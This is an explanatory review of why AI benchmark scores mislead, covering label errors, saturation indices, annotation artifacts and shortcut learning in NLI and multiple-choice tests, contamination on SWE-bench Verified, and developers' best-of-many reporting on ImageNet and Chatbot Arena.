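In *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues relabelled the ImageNet validation images. They collected candidate labels from a range of models, asked people which ones applied, and counted any confirmed label as correct. Recent models' gains were substantially smaller on the new labels than on the old ones. The best models also agreed with the new labels more often than the original labels did, so the original labels were now less accurate than the models they were used to grade. Beyer and colleagues thought ImageNet could remain a useful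 benchmark with the new labels.

Harder benchmarks can have more errors because fewer people can check the answers. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 expert-level questions. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) describes a close review of 99 of its physics questions, in which 16 reference answers were incorrect or made no physical sense. Someone who answered all 99 correctly would score about 84%. The reviewers chose questions that need several steps of reasoning, so the error rate may differ in the rest of the exam.

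### An index of saturation for 60 language benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues tried to measure how common saturation is. They found 190 benchmarks in 61 reports that major AI developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept text-only benchmarks that were widely used and had good leaderboard data, then added others to cover more languages and formats, for a total of 60.

For each benchmark, they compared the highest score on the leaderboard, s₁, with the fifth-highest, s₅:

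SE = √([s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / m)

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

saturation index = exp(−R²)

SE is the standard error of the difference between the two scores, roughly how far apart they would typically be by chance if the models were equally good. R is the actual gap divided by SE. The index is 1 when the scores are equal and falls towards 0 as the gap grows.

Normally m would be the number of test items, n, but Akhtar and colleagues use √n. Their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and if m were n, the largest would have such small standard errors that they would almost never count as saturated.

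Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which the study calls high or very high saturation. Fourteen of these had an index of at least 0.9.

Age and test-set size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Larger test sets were associated with lower saturation. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. This trend isn't statistically significant on its own, but age was a consistent predictor when Akhtar and colleagues analysed all the properties together. Once they accounted for age, citation counts had no detectable effect.

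Several supposed protections against saturation made no detectable difference, including private test data and free-form answers instead of multiple choice. Multilingual benchmarks were less saturated than English-only ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average. Expert-written benchmarks were less saturated than others of comparable age, but the remaining age differences between the groups make it hard to say how much the experts helped.

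### How far the result depends on the formula

Part of the effect of test-set size comes from the formula itself, because more items reduce the standard error, which lowers the index even if the scores stay the same.

Using √n matters even more, because it treats 1,000 items as 32. Suppose the best model scores 91% on 1,000 items and the fifth-best scores 89%. With √n, the standard error is 7.5 points and the index is 0.93, which counts as very high saturation. With all 1,000 items, the standard error is 1.3 points and the index is 0.11, which counts as low.

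The table shows what happens to five benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues discuss in detail. The last two columns give the results of their formula using the full number of items.

| Benchmark | Items | Gap between first and fifth, in points | Index with √n | Index with n | Gap in standard errors, with n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench (mixed, regularly updated) | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.6 |
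| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.14 | 1.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | below 0.001 | 2.9 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | below 0.001 | 4.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | below 0.001 | 8.7 |

A gap of about two standard errors is the usual threshold for statistical significance. The gap on LiveCodeBench is well above that threshold, yet the study classifies the benchmark as highly saturated. On MATH-500 and LiveBench, neither version of the formula separates the first and fifth models.

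LiveBench also shows that the index can't distinguish saturation from stagnation. The index's formula doesn't measure distance from the ceiling, and Akhtar and colleagues take the best score so far as the ceiling. LiveBench's top models score only about 79%, so by the study's definition the benchmark has stagnated.

Akhtar and colleagues also tested other settings. When they used the full number of items, the order of the benchmarks from most to least saturated was similar (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% stayed in the same one of the study's five bands. The study is therefore good evidence about which benchmarks are more saturated than others, but weak evidence that nearly half are saturated.

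It isn't obvious which setting is better. Scores also vary with the wording of prompts and the scoring software, so accounting only for the random choice of items makes them look too precise. On the other hand, both settings treat the two models' scores as independent, although the models answer the same items. Paired comparisons, like those on the recovered MNIST digits, can often detect smaller differences. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 benchmark articles, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

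The finding about private test data is weaker still, because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to show that secrecy makes no difference. If two of the four were saturated, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all private benchmarks that are saturated would run from about 7% to 93%. Akhtar and colleagues are still probably right that secrecy alone doesn't prevent saturation, since GLUE kept its test labels private and models passed its human baseline in little more than a year.

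There are other reasons to keep test data private. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the saturation study, recommend hiding a benchmark's questions and publishing its design. Their main concern is contamination, the presence of test material in a model's training data, which inflates scores whether or not the benchmark is saturated. They also note that secrecy is hard to maintain, because testing a commercial model means sending the questions to the company's servers, where the company can log them.

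### ARC-AGI and the speed of change

Akhtar and colleagues name ARC-AGI as a benchmark that was still unsaturated after years of use. Its puzzles require the solver to infer a rule from a few examples of coloured grids. Scores have risen a long way since they collected their leaderboard data. Chollet and colleagues (2025) report in *ARC-AGI-2* that OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on the second version in May 2025. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% on it in November 2026, according to ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark. One high score doesn't prove saturation, since other models may be far behind, but later models can improve on it by at most 4.2 points.

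ARC Prize released the third version of its benchmark in March 2026, when the best models scored under 1% and people could solve every environment in it. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% with the standard test setup and 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard setup, so the ranking of the two models depends on which Astra score is used. A saturation index based on the number of test items does not account for uncertainty from the test setup, which is about 30 points for Astra.

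### Unreliable answers behind a high average

An average score near the ceiling can also hide inconsistency. Two models could both score 97% even though one always fails the same 3% of tasks and the other has a 3% chance of failing any task on each try. If each model tried every task four times, the first would be right all four times on 97% of tasks, but the second on only about 89%.

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) looked for such inconsistency on tasks that people find easy. The exam has 544 prompts, in families of four close variants. In one prompt, the model is given a picture of coffee mugs and has to count those in front that have no steam rising from them.

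The five best of the 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. The same five averaged 85.8% when they had to be right across repeated tries and the variants in a family. The best of them reached 92.4%, and the weakest of the 18 scored below 20%. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with visual perception than with text.

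These figures overstate how often models fail at easy tasks in general. Kelly and colleagues started each family from a question that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries, and they kept only questions where a failure would seem absurd. But this selection doesn't explain away the inconsistency, because the best models could solve every family when one success in four tries was enough.

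Safety claims usually depend on the worst performance rather than the average. If an AI agent takes 1,000 actions a day and each has an independent 0.1% chance of causing harm, the chance of at least one harmful action that day is 63%. Someone who wants dangerous instructions from a model can keep rephrasing the request and needs to succeed only once.

Benchmarks of ordinary size can't measure very low failure rates. A model that passes all 1,000 items of a safety test could still have a failure rate of up to 0.3%, at 95% confidence. Two models with true failure rates of 0.01% and 0.1% could easily both score 100%, although one would fail ten times as often in use.

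## Clues in the data that let models score without the skill

Models can score well on a test set without having the skill it was meant to measure, even if its labels are correct, it leaves room for improvement and it has never been reused. One cause is annotation artifacts, which are patterns in the data that give away the right answer. The best-documented cases come from natural language inference (NLI), the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Four of the nine tasks in GLUE are NLI.

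### How crowd workers leave clues

A natural language inference (NLI) example has two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. The label is "entailment" if the hypothesis must be true given the premise, "contradiction" if it can't be, and "neutral" if it might be. To make the Stanford NLI dataset (SNLI), researchers showed crowd workers a premise taken from a photo caption and asked them to write one hypothesis of each kind. They later made MNLI, one of the GLUE tasks, in the same way from more varied text.

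Adding a negative word is a quick way to write a contradiction. For a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks, one worker wrote that she was "not taking money for any of her sticks". Other workers wrote that nobody was there, or that the people in the photo were sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. For neutral hypotheses, workers often added a reason or purpose, and for entailments they made the premise vaguer.

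Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, suspect that the instructions encouraged some of these habits. SNLI's guidelines gave "animals outdoors" as the sample answer for two dogs running through a field, and "animal" and "outdoors" are among the five words most strongly associated with entailment in the dataset. Length is also a clue, since about half of the hypotheses with at least 12 words are neutral.

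Even if every label is correct, a classifier learns whatever reduces its errors on the training labels. If nearly all hypotheses containing "nobody" are contradictions, the classifier can get them right by associating the word with that label, without using the premise. Those examples then produce few errors, so training on them does little to teach it to compare the two sentences. Such a classifier would label "Nobody is on the beach" a contradiction even if the premise were "The beach is deserted".

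### Classifiers that never see the premise

To measure how much the clues help, Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone, using only which words and word pairs occurred. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues did the same with a neural network on ten datasets in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018). Without the premise, a classifier should do no better than always guessing the most common label.

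| Dataset | Study | Accuracy from the hypothesis alone | Accuracy from the most common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Gururangan and colleagues | 67.0% | 34.3% |
| SNLI | Poliak and colleagues | 69.0% | 34.3% |
| MNLI, same kinds of text as in training | Gururangan and colleagues | 53.9% | 35.4% |
| MNLI, other kinds of text | Gururangan and colleagues | 52.3% | 35.2% |
| SciTail (science questions) | Poliak and colleagues | 66.6% | 60.0% |
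| SICK (rule-generated sentences) | Poliak and colleagues | 56.9% | 56.9% |

The neural network did better than always guessing the most common label on six of the ten datasets. Its largest relative gains were on SNLI and MNLI, the only two for which workers wrote the hypotheses. But artifacts can also come from automatic methods. In the FN+ dataset, a program replaced words with supposed paraphrases, which sometimes produced nonsense such as "That is the way the system creations". Bad grammar was therefore a sign that the hypothesis didn't follow. Of 50 hypotheses that the network correctly marked as not entailed, only 20% were grammatical.

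To test how far the best models of the time relied on these clues, Gururangan and colleagues split the test sets into an easy part, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and a hard part, which it got wrong. The best of three leading models scored 93.4% on the easy part of SNLI and 72.7% on the hard part. A model that used only the classifier's clues would have scored 0% on the hard part, so this one had learned something more. The hard part may contain more ambiguous examples, which would account for some of the drop. The three models ranked in the same order on both parts.

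GLUE included MNLI, and Wang and colleagues recommended SNLI as extra training material for it. The first release of QNLI, another GLUE dataset, had an artifact that made the task easier than intended, so they had to replace it. They checked GLUE's expert-written diagnostic set with two hypothesis-only classifiers, which scored 32.7% and 36.4%, close to chance.

### Measuring the link between a word and a label

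Gururangan and colleagues used pointwise mutual information (PMI) to find the words that give labels away:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label)) ]

The top of the fraction is the share of all hypotheses that have both the word and the label. The bottom is what that share would be if word and label were unrelated. The fraction also equals the label's share among hypotheses with the word, divided by its share among all hypotheses. PMI is 0 when the word carries no information about the label and positive when the two occur together more often than chance.

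Poliak and colleagues report that "sleeping" occurs in 108 SNLI hypotheses, 88% of which are contradictions. About a third of all SNLI hypotheses are contradictions, so contradictions are 2.64 times as common among hypotheses containing the word as among all hypotheses (0.88 / 0.333). The pointwise mutual information (PMI) between the word and the label is the base-2 logarithm of this ratio, 1.40.

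| Word | Hypotheses containing it | Share that are contradictions | PMI | PMI after adding 100 to each count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 52 | 100% | 1.58 | 0.37 |
| sleeping | 108 | 88% | 1.40 | 0.52 |
| no | 31 | 84% | 1.33 | 0.19 |

Plain PMI gives a word that occurs only once, in a contradiction, the same score as "Nobody". To correct this, Gururangan and colleagues added 100 to each word's count under each label. For "sleeping", this raises the contradiction count from 95 to 195 and the total from 108 to 408. The contradiction share falls to 48% and the PMI to 0.52, which is now higher than the PMI for the rarer "Nobody".

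Even the most predictive words occur in only a small share of hypotheses. A classifier reaches 67% accuracy by combining many weak clues, so deleting a few words from the data wouldn't solve the problem. Removing examples could even create new clues. If researchers removed every contradiction containing "no", the word would become a sign of entailment or neutrality.

### Why a test set made the same way doesn't help

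SNLI's test examples came from the same process as its training examples, so a classifier that relies on the clues keeps its accuracy on the test set. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) describes this as an additional advantage that leads researchers to overestimate the models. The score still accurately estimates how often the model will be right about similar sentence pairs, but it is a mistake to treat it as an estimate of how well the model can tell whether one sentence follows from another.

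Changing the subject matter isn't enough to remove the clues either. One of MNLI's two test sets takes its premises from kinds of text that don't occur in the training data, but its hypotheses were written in the same way. The hypothesis-only classifier scored less than two points lower on that set than on the other.

The main difference between an artifact and adaptive overfitting is that an artifact persists in fresh examples from the same source, while adaptive overfitting disappears on them. An artifact is in the data before anyone submits a model, so secret labels and submission limits don't remove it. A larger test set doesn't either, though it makes adaptive overfitting harder. A larger training set gives models more examples to learn the artifact from.

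### HANS: examples where word overlap gives the wrong answer

Hypothesis-only classifiers can't detect clues that involve both sentences, such as word overlap. "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge", and a model can get this right just because nearly all the words match. But a model that relies on overlap would also wrongly label "The actor was paid by the judge" as entailing "The actor paid the judge".

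McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, found 2,158 examples in MNLI's training data where the overlap rule gives the right answer and only 261 where it fails. They then built HANS, a test of 30,000 sentence pairs generated from 30 templates. The hypothesis in every pair reuses words from the premise but follows from it in only half the pairs, so guessing gets 50%. The table shows the results for BERT, which scored 84% on MNLI.

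| What the hypothesis repeats | Example where it doesn't follow | BERT's accuracy when it follows | BERT's accuracy when it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words in any order | The doctor was paid by the actor → The doctor paid the actor | 95% | 16% |
| Consecutive words | The doctor near the actor danced → The actor danced | 99% | 4% |
| A complete grammatical unit | If the artist slept, the actor ran → The artist slept | 98% | 16% |

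Three other models scored at most 11% on pairs where the hypothesis doesn't follow from the premise. The sentences are somewhat hard for people too, with crowd workers scoring 76% and linguists 97%. But the crowd workers did about equally well on both kinds of pair, so difficulty alone doesn't explain BERT's lopsided errors.

McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 similar examples to the MNLI training data and retrained BERT. The retrained model got essentially everything in HANS right, but its MNLI score rose only from 84.1% to 84.4%. A model that failed on most of the misleading pairs and one that solved essentially all of them therefore scored almost the same on the MNLI test set.

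Part of this improvement came from learning the templates. When the team left some sentence types out of the extra training data, BERT did well on some of the missing types and got 0% on others. On a separate set of short comparisons with different vocabulary, it improved from 28% to 73% on the pairs where the hypothesis doesn't follow.

HANS is good evidence that BERT had learned a bad rule, but not that the rule produced most of its MNLI score. Only 2,419 training examples, or 0.6% of the total, have full word overlap, so a model could get every such example wrong and lose very little accuracy on a test set with similar proportions.

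### An argument test that BERT passed without the argument

In other cases, clues may explain the whole result. *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) studied a task in which a model reads a claim and a reason and picks the assumption that connects them. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right assumption is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do.

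BERT's best run scored 77%, three points below the average for untrained people. Niven and Kao were suspicious because the task seems to require knowledge that nobody had given the model. They found that "not" appeared in only one of the two assumptions in 64% of items, and that choosing that assumption was right 61% of the time. In the test set, it was right only 52% of the time, so BERT must also have used other clues.

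BERT's best score was 71% when it was given only the two assumptions, without the claim or reason. Adding the reason raised the best score by four points, and adding the claim raised it by two. Niven and Kao add these figures and conclude that such clues account for all of the 77%. This is a weak argument because the figures compare only the best of 20 runs in each setting. In the median run, adding the reason lowered BERT's score.

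In their other, much stronger test, they copied each item, negated the claim and switched the right answer. For example, when the claim becomes that Google *is* a harmful monopoly, the right connecting assumption is that all other search engines redirect to it. Each assumption is now right once and wrong once, so a model that ignores the claim must score exactly 50%. A model like this that gets 77% of the originals right will get 23% of the copies right. BERT averaged 50% on the combined set, and its best run got 53%.

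### Clues in pictures

Image datasets contain similar clues, because backgrounds, textures and nearby objects often appear with a particular class. McCoy and colleagues cite a network that recognised monkeys well in their usual surroundings but could label a monkey holding a guitar as a human. Its training pictures showed guitars with people but not with monkeys. Test photographs from the same source would mostly contain the same combinations, so the network's score would stay high.

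Questions about pictures can also contain clues in their wording. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, examined two benchmarks of spatial understanding whose questions come from templates. In VSI-Bench, which uses videos of rooms, the answer to more than half of the counting questions is "2". Some CV-Bench questions ask which of two objects is closer to the camera. Books are the answer in 60 of the 64 that mention them, and a bookcase is the answer in none of the 42 that mention one.

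To measure how much such patterns can raise a score, the team trained a language model on the text of four fifths of a benchmark's questions and their answers, then tested it on the remaining fifth. They repeated this with each fifth held out in turn. The model never saw an image. Training raised its score from 24.7 to 42.7 on VSI-Bench and from 47.3 to 60.3 on CV-Bench.

The same training made almost no difference on MMMU, a benchmark whose questions call for specialist knowledge as well as an image. Yet OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions correctly without the images. Brown and colleagues conclude that the model mostly used knowledge it already had, rather than patterns specific to the test.

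*MIRAGE* (2026) reports that leading models keep 70–80% of their usual accuracy on image benchmarks when the images are missing, and that they may describe the missing image as if they had seen it. Some of that accuracy comes from lucky guesses. A model that normally gets 60% on questions with four options would get about 25% by guessing at random, which is 42% of its usual accuracy. Some designers now build a test for missing inputs into the benchmark. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), which introduces a Polish image-and-text benchmark, tests models once without the image and once without the question.

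### Answering without the question

Early NLI models learned each task from its own training set. Current language models are usually tested without this training, so they have less opportunity to learn one dataset's patterns. But the clues are still there to learn. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small language model to pick the right option without seeing the question and tested it on items it hadn't trained on.

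| Benchmark | Accuracy from the options alone | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA v2 (common misconceptions) | 83% | 50% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 39% | 25% |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) | 41% | 10% |
| MMMU-Pro (a harder version of MMMU, also without images) | 51% | 10% |

Some of these benchmarks were attempts to fix earlier ones. MMLU-Pro has ten options per question instead of MMLU's four, which should make guessing harder, but a language model wrote the extra wrong answers. The trained classifier did slightly better on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU, even though chance accuracy was 15 points lower. The first step in building MMMU-Pro was to remove questions that language models could answer without the image, but the classifier still got half of the items right.

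HellaSwag, a test of common sense, has a similar problem. Models score very high on it when they see only the answer options. *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (2025) attributes this to the fact that people wrote the right answers and a model wrote the wrong ones. A classifier can learn to tell which answer a person wrote. Chandak and colleagues left out the questions and still got 87% on HellaSwag and 93% on GoldenSwag, a subset that other researchers had selected to reduce such problems.

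### When using a clue is an error

Real data are full of regularities, and using them is often part of the skill. Poliak and colleagues found an example in a dataset containing hypotheses such as "Experts were sentient" and "The campaign was sentient". Their network correctly accepted the first and rejected the second without being given the premise. It had learned that experts can be sentient and campaigns can't, which is a fact about the world rather than a habit of crowd workers, such as writing "nobody".

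Models can also work out an answer from incomplete information. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 language models only the answer options from three benchmarks. All scored well above chance, and GPT-5 got 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions unrelated to ARC-AGI. In their written reasoning, three of the models sometimes used shallow tricks, such as picking the "messiest" number, but more often they recalled facts, ruled out false options or tried to guess the missing question. When they guessed the question on ARC, the guess matched the real one in 83% of the cases they answered correctly and 9% of those they answered wrongly. Some of the guesses may have been memories of the benchmark, and written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer.

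*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) audited 12 multiple-choice benchmarks for items with shortcuts. It counted an item only if models chose the right option without seeing the question and also failed to guess the question. If the options are styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can, a model may pick the can because it is the only drink, which is a shortcut. It may instead work out that the question is probably about recycling, and the audit excluded such cases. On TruthfulQA, this exclusion cut the share of suspect items from 83% to 6%. Removing the suspect items from all 12 benchmarks left the ranking of ten models unchanged.

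This is compatible with the 83% that Chandak and colleagues found on TruthfulQA v2. They trained a classifier to find any pattern that separates right from wrong options, while the audit looked at what existing models do without such training. Chandak and colleagues also point out that a model doesn't have to use these patterns when it can see the question.

Whether using a clue is an error depends on what people conclude from the score. A model that knows how tall refrigerators usually are has learned something useful. But its right answer to "How tall is the refrigerator?" is poor evidence that it can measure objects in a video, and it will probably fail on an unusually small refrigerator, where it most needs to use the video. Similarly, if a model gives the same answer after someone reverses the claim in an argument, its score is poor evidence that it understands arguments.

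A clue that today's models ignore can still become a problem. In the blog post *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, shash42 argues that once a benchmark becomes popular, developers will find the easiest way to raise its score, which may not involve the skill in its name. Brown and colleagues saw how easily this can happen when they trained a video model on 10,000 new questions made with VSI-Bench's templates. The model's score on VSI-Bench rose by 20.4 points with the videos and 18.8 without them.

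## What competition for leaderboard rank does to research and reporting

Developers have good reasons to look for the easiest way to raise a score. A leaderboard gives each model one number and a public rank, and other people reward a high rank. Researchers mostly gain reputation. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) describes good benchmark results as a form of scientific capital, and cites the complaint that new ideas are hard to publish unless they beat the best existing score. For companies, the reward is money. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, NeurIPS 2026) says that leaderboard performance translates directly into market position, investment and attention from regulators. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) points out that the EU's AI Act even gives benchmarks a role in deciding which general-purpose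 models pose systemic risks.

These rewards can distort scores without anyone cheating. It is enough that developers try many things and report the best result.

### The best of ten equally good models

Suppose a company trains ten variants of a model, each with a true accuracy of exactly 80%, and scores each on its own random sample of 1,000 questions. The standard error of each score is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or about 1.3 percentage points. The highest of ten such scores is on average 1.54 standard errors above the true accuracy, so if the company reports its highest score, it will typically report about 82%.

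If a rival has an equally good model but tests only one version, each of the eleven scores is equally likely to be the highest, so the rival comes first one time in eleven.

| Variants tested | Average inflation of the best score, in standard errors | Inflation in the example, in points | Chance of beating an equally good rival that tests one variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.7 | 67% |
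| 10 | 1.54 | 1.9 | 91% |
| 27 | 2.00 | 2.5 | 96% |
| 50 | 2.25 | 2.8 | 98% |

The figures in the table apply when each variant's luck is independent. But variants scored on the same questions share much of their luck, because similar models tend to get the same questions wrong. If the correlation between their scores is 0.75, the inflation is half as large as in the table.

Real variants also differ in quality. If their true accuracies vary as much as their scores vary by chance, the top scorer of ten will beat the average variant by about 2.8 points and keep about half of that lead on a fresh test. Testing many variants is therefore a sensible way to find a good model, but it is a mistake to report the winning score as if it came from a fresh test.

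### Baidu's extra submissions to ImageNet

In June 2015, ImageNet (2015) reported that a team at the Chinese technology company Baidu had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions to its test server in under six months. The limit of two submissions a week would have allowed about 48. The team made more than 40 in one five-day period in March.

The organisers explained that extra submissions let a team pick the best of many nearly identical models and use test results to decide what to work on next. They declared Baidu's results not directly comparable with those of other teams and asked the company not to submit to the server or the challenge for 12 months. The team's leader, Ren Wu, apologised for what the team called a mistake. Baidu later dismissed Wu, who told AIwire (2015) that the team had broken no rules.

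Picking the model with the best test score probably gained the team little. An error rate of around 5% on 100,000 test images has a standard error of 0.07 percentage points, so the best of 200 equally good entries would look about 0.2 points better than it was, or less if the entries were similar. A difference that small matters only when the leading teams are almost tied. The benefit of using test scores to guide research is harder to estimate, because it depends on what the team changed in response.

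The organisers caught this because every submission went through their server. Nobody keeps such a record for the public validation images.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, which started in 2023, has no fixed set of questions. Anyone can enter a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which on the usual scale gives:

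P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A) / 400))

With a lead of 100 points, a model should win 64% of its contests. With a lead of 17 points, it should win 52%.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some companies tested several unreleased variants at once and published only the one they preferred. Between January and March 2025, they counted 27 variants from Meta, shortly before it released Llama 4, and ten from Google. They found none from academic laboratories. Different users vote on each variant, so the chance errors in the variants' scores are close to independent and the table above roughly applies.

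*The Leaderboard Illusion* is inconsistent about how much picking the best of several variants raises a score. Its simulation adds about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 points for twenty in another. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* says the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores, and estimates a gain of about 11 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. With 3,000 votes against equally strong opponents, a score has a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of 50 equal variants would score about 14 points too high. A gain of 100 points would require large, real differences in how much voters liked the variants.

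Singh and colleagues also ran a small experiment on the site, submitting two identical copies of one of their models. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. LMArena correctly objected that the confidence intervals, about 20 points on either side of each score, overlap. But if noise can move a model past four competitors, a company that submits more copies has a better chance of a high rank. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, and some of that gap may reflect a real difference in quality.

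According to LMArena, the bias disappears as new votes arrive. Its operators promised that if a company tested more than ten models in parallel, they would mark the score as provisional until it had 2,000 fresh votes. If the site pools old and new votes, doubling the number of votes halves the inflation, so a model that had 2,000 votes at release would still have about half of its original inflation when the provisional mark is removed.

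The two sides also disagree about access. LMArena says its testing policy has been public since March 2024 and any developer may submit as many variants as the system can handle. Singh and colleagues say they learned of the practice only when they asked why their own models appeared so rarely. Both sides have an interest in the outcome, since several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the Arena, and LMArena depends on developers taking part.

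In another reply, the operators stressed that they publish a score only for the model a company releases. Simon Willison, a software developer and blogger, objected that companies can still use the unpublished scores to choose which model to release, and that readers never learn how many others did worse.

Companies can also train on what users type. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 models with downloadable weights received 29.7% between them. When the team raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but its performance on other tasks improved little.

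LMArena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and uses a language model as the judge, so the result doesn't show what would happen with human voters. Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because its results correlate 98.6% with the Arena's. But that correlation comes from models in general and may not hold for a model trained on this kind of prompt.

### How SWE-bench Verified lost its value

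SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming tasks. In each, a model gets the code of a public software project and a description of a problem, and has to write a fix that passes tests it can't see. OpenAI published the benchmark in August 2024, after software engineers had screened the tasks for faults. AI developers soon made its scores a standard part of model announcements.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) explained why the company had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. Engineers had re-examined 138 tasks that an earlier model, o3, did not solve consistently, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need, such as a particular function name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features missing from the task description.

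By these percentages, about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark, were faulty. If all were impossible to solve from the description alone, an honest solver could score at most 84%. The best reported score was already 80.9%. Epoch AI, a research group, had earlier put the error rate at 5–10% on its *SWE-bench Verified* page, which now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

Contamination made the problem of faulty tests worse, because a model that has memorized the original fix can reproduce the details that the tests require. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description didn't clearly specify. The model's written reasoning included the detail that the software's developers had added this parameter around version 4.1. The 31 tasks account for 6.2 points, about as much as the best score had risen in the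 previous six months, though contamination may not explain all 31.

OpenAI looked for contamination elsewhere by having one model question three others over up to 15 turns per task. GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced original fixes or exact details of task descriptions. The questioning model was given the answers, so OpenAI also checked for cases where it had revealed too much. The examples are good evidence that all three models had seen some of the tasks, but they don't show how many points each model gained as a result. They also don't suggest that anyone cheated, because the tasks come from public code that developers use for training anyway.

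OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as the replacement. In eight months, the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI then audited it too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, automated checks with human review found 200 broken tasks, and a separate group of engineers found 249. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation, on 8 July 2026 according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*.

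If the engineers were right, only 66% of the tasks are sound, so at least 14 points of the best model's score must come from broken tasks. With the lower count of broken tasks, the minimum is 8 points. Some broken tasks have tests so lenient that a model can pass them with an incomplete fix, without having memorized the answer. OpenAI competes with the companies whose models lead these tables, so it has a stake in which benchmarks it drops. But it published examples of the faults in SWE-bench Verified, which other researchers can check.

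### How the choice of tasks changes the winner

Even a clean benchmark with honest reporting can favour one model through its choice of tasks. In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) recalculated SuperGLUE's average for about 55 models using different subsets of its eight tasks. The 70 possible four-task subsets produced six different winners and almost 60 different orderings of the top three.

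The choice of tasks changed which of six models came first, but the other 49 never did. Many of the leaders were modifications of the same basic design. Some of the reshuffling is probably chance, since very small differences in score can reorder such similar models. The result is therefore a good reason to disregard which of several nearly equal models ranks first, but a weaker reason to doubt large gaps.

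Ranking by average score also favors models that do well across all tasks, so a model that is excellent at one task and poor at the other seven will rank low, even if somebody needs only that task. Dehghani and colleagues describe how researchers have more freedom to choose their own tasks and settings in fields without a standard benchmark, such as recommender systems (which suggest films or products) and reinforcement learning (training by reward), and so can fit the test to the model. A shared benchmark removes that freedom but gives its designers a great deal of influence.

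Developers may respond to a leaderboard's influence by training for the tasks it tests. Suppose that 100 tasks matter equally to users and a leaderboard tests 20 of them. One version of a model improves by 5 points on those 20 and not at all on the rest, an average gain of 1 point across all 100. Another improves by 3 points on every task. The leaderboard ranks the first version higher, although the second improves three times as much on the tasks users need. No test question has leaked, and fresh questions on the same 20 tasks would give the same ranking.

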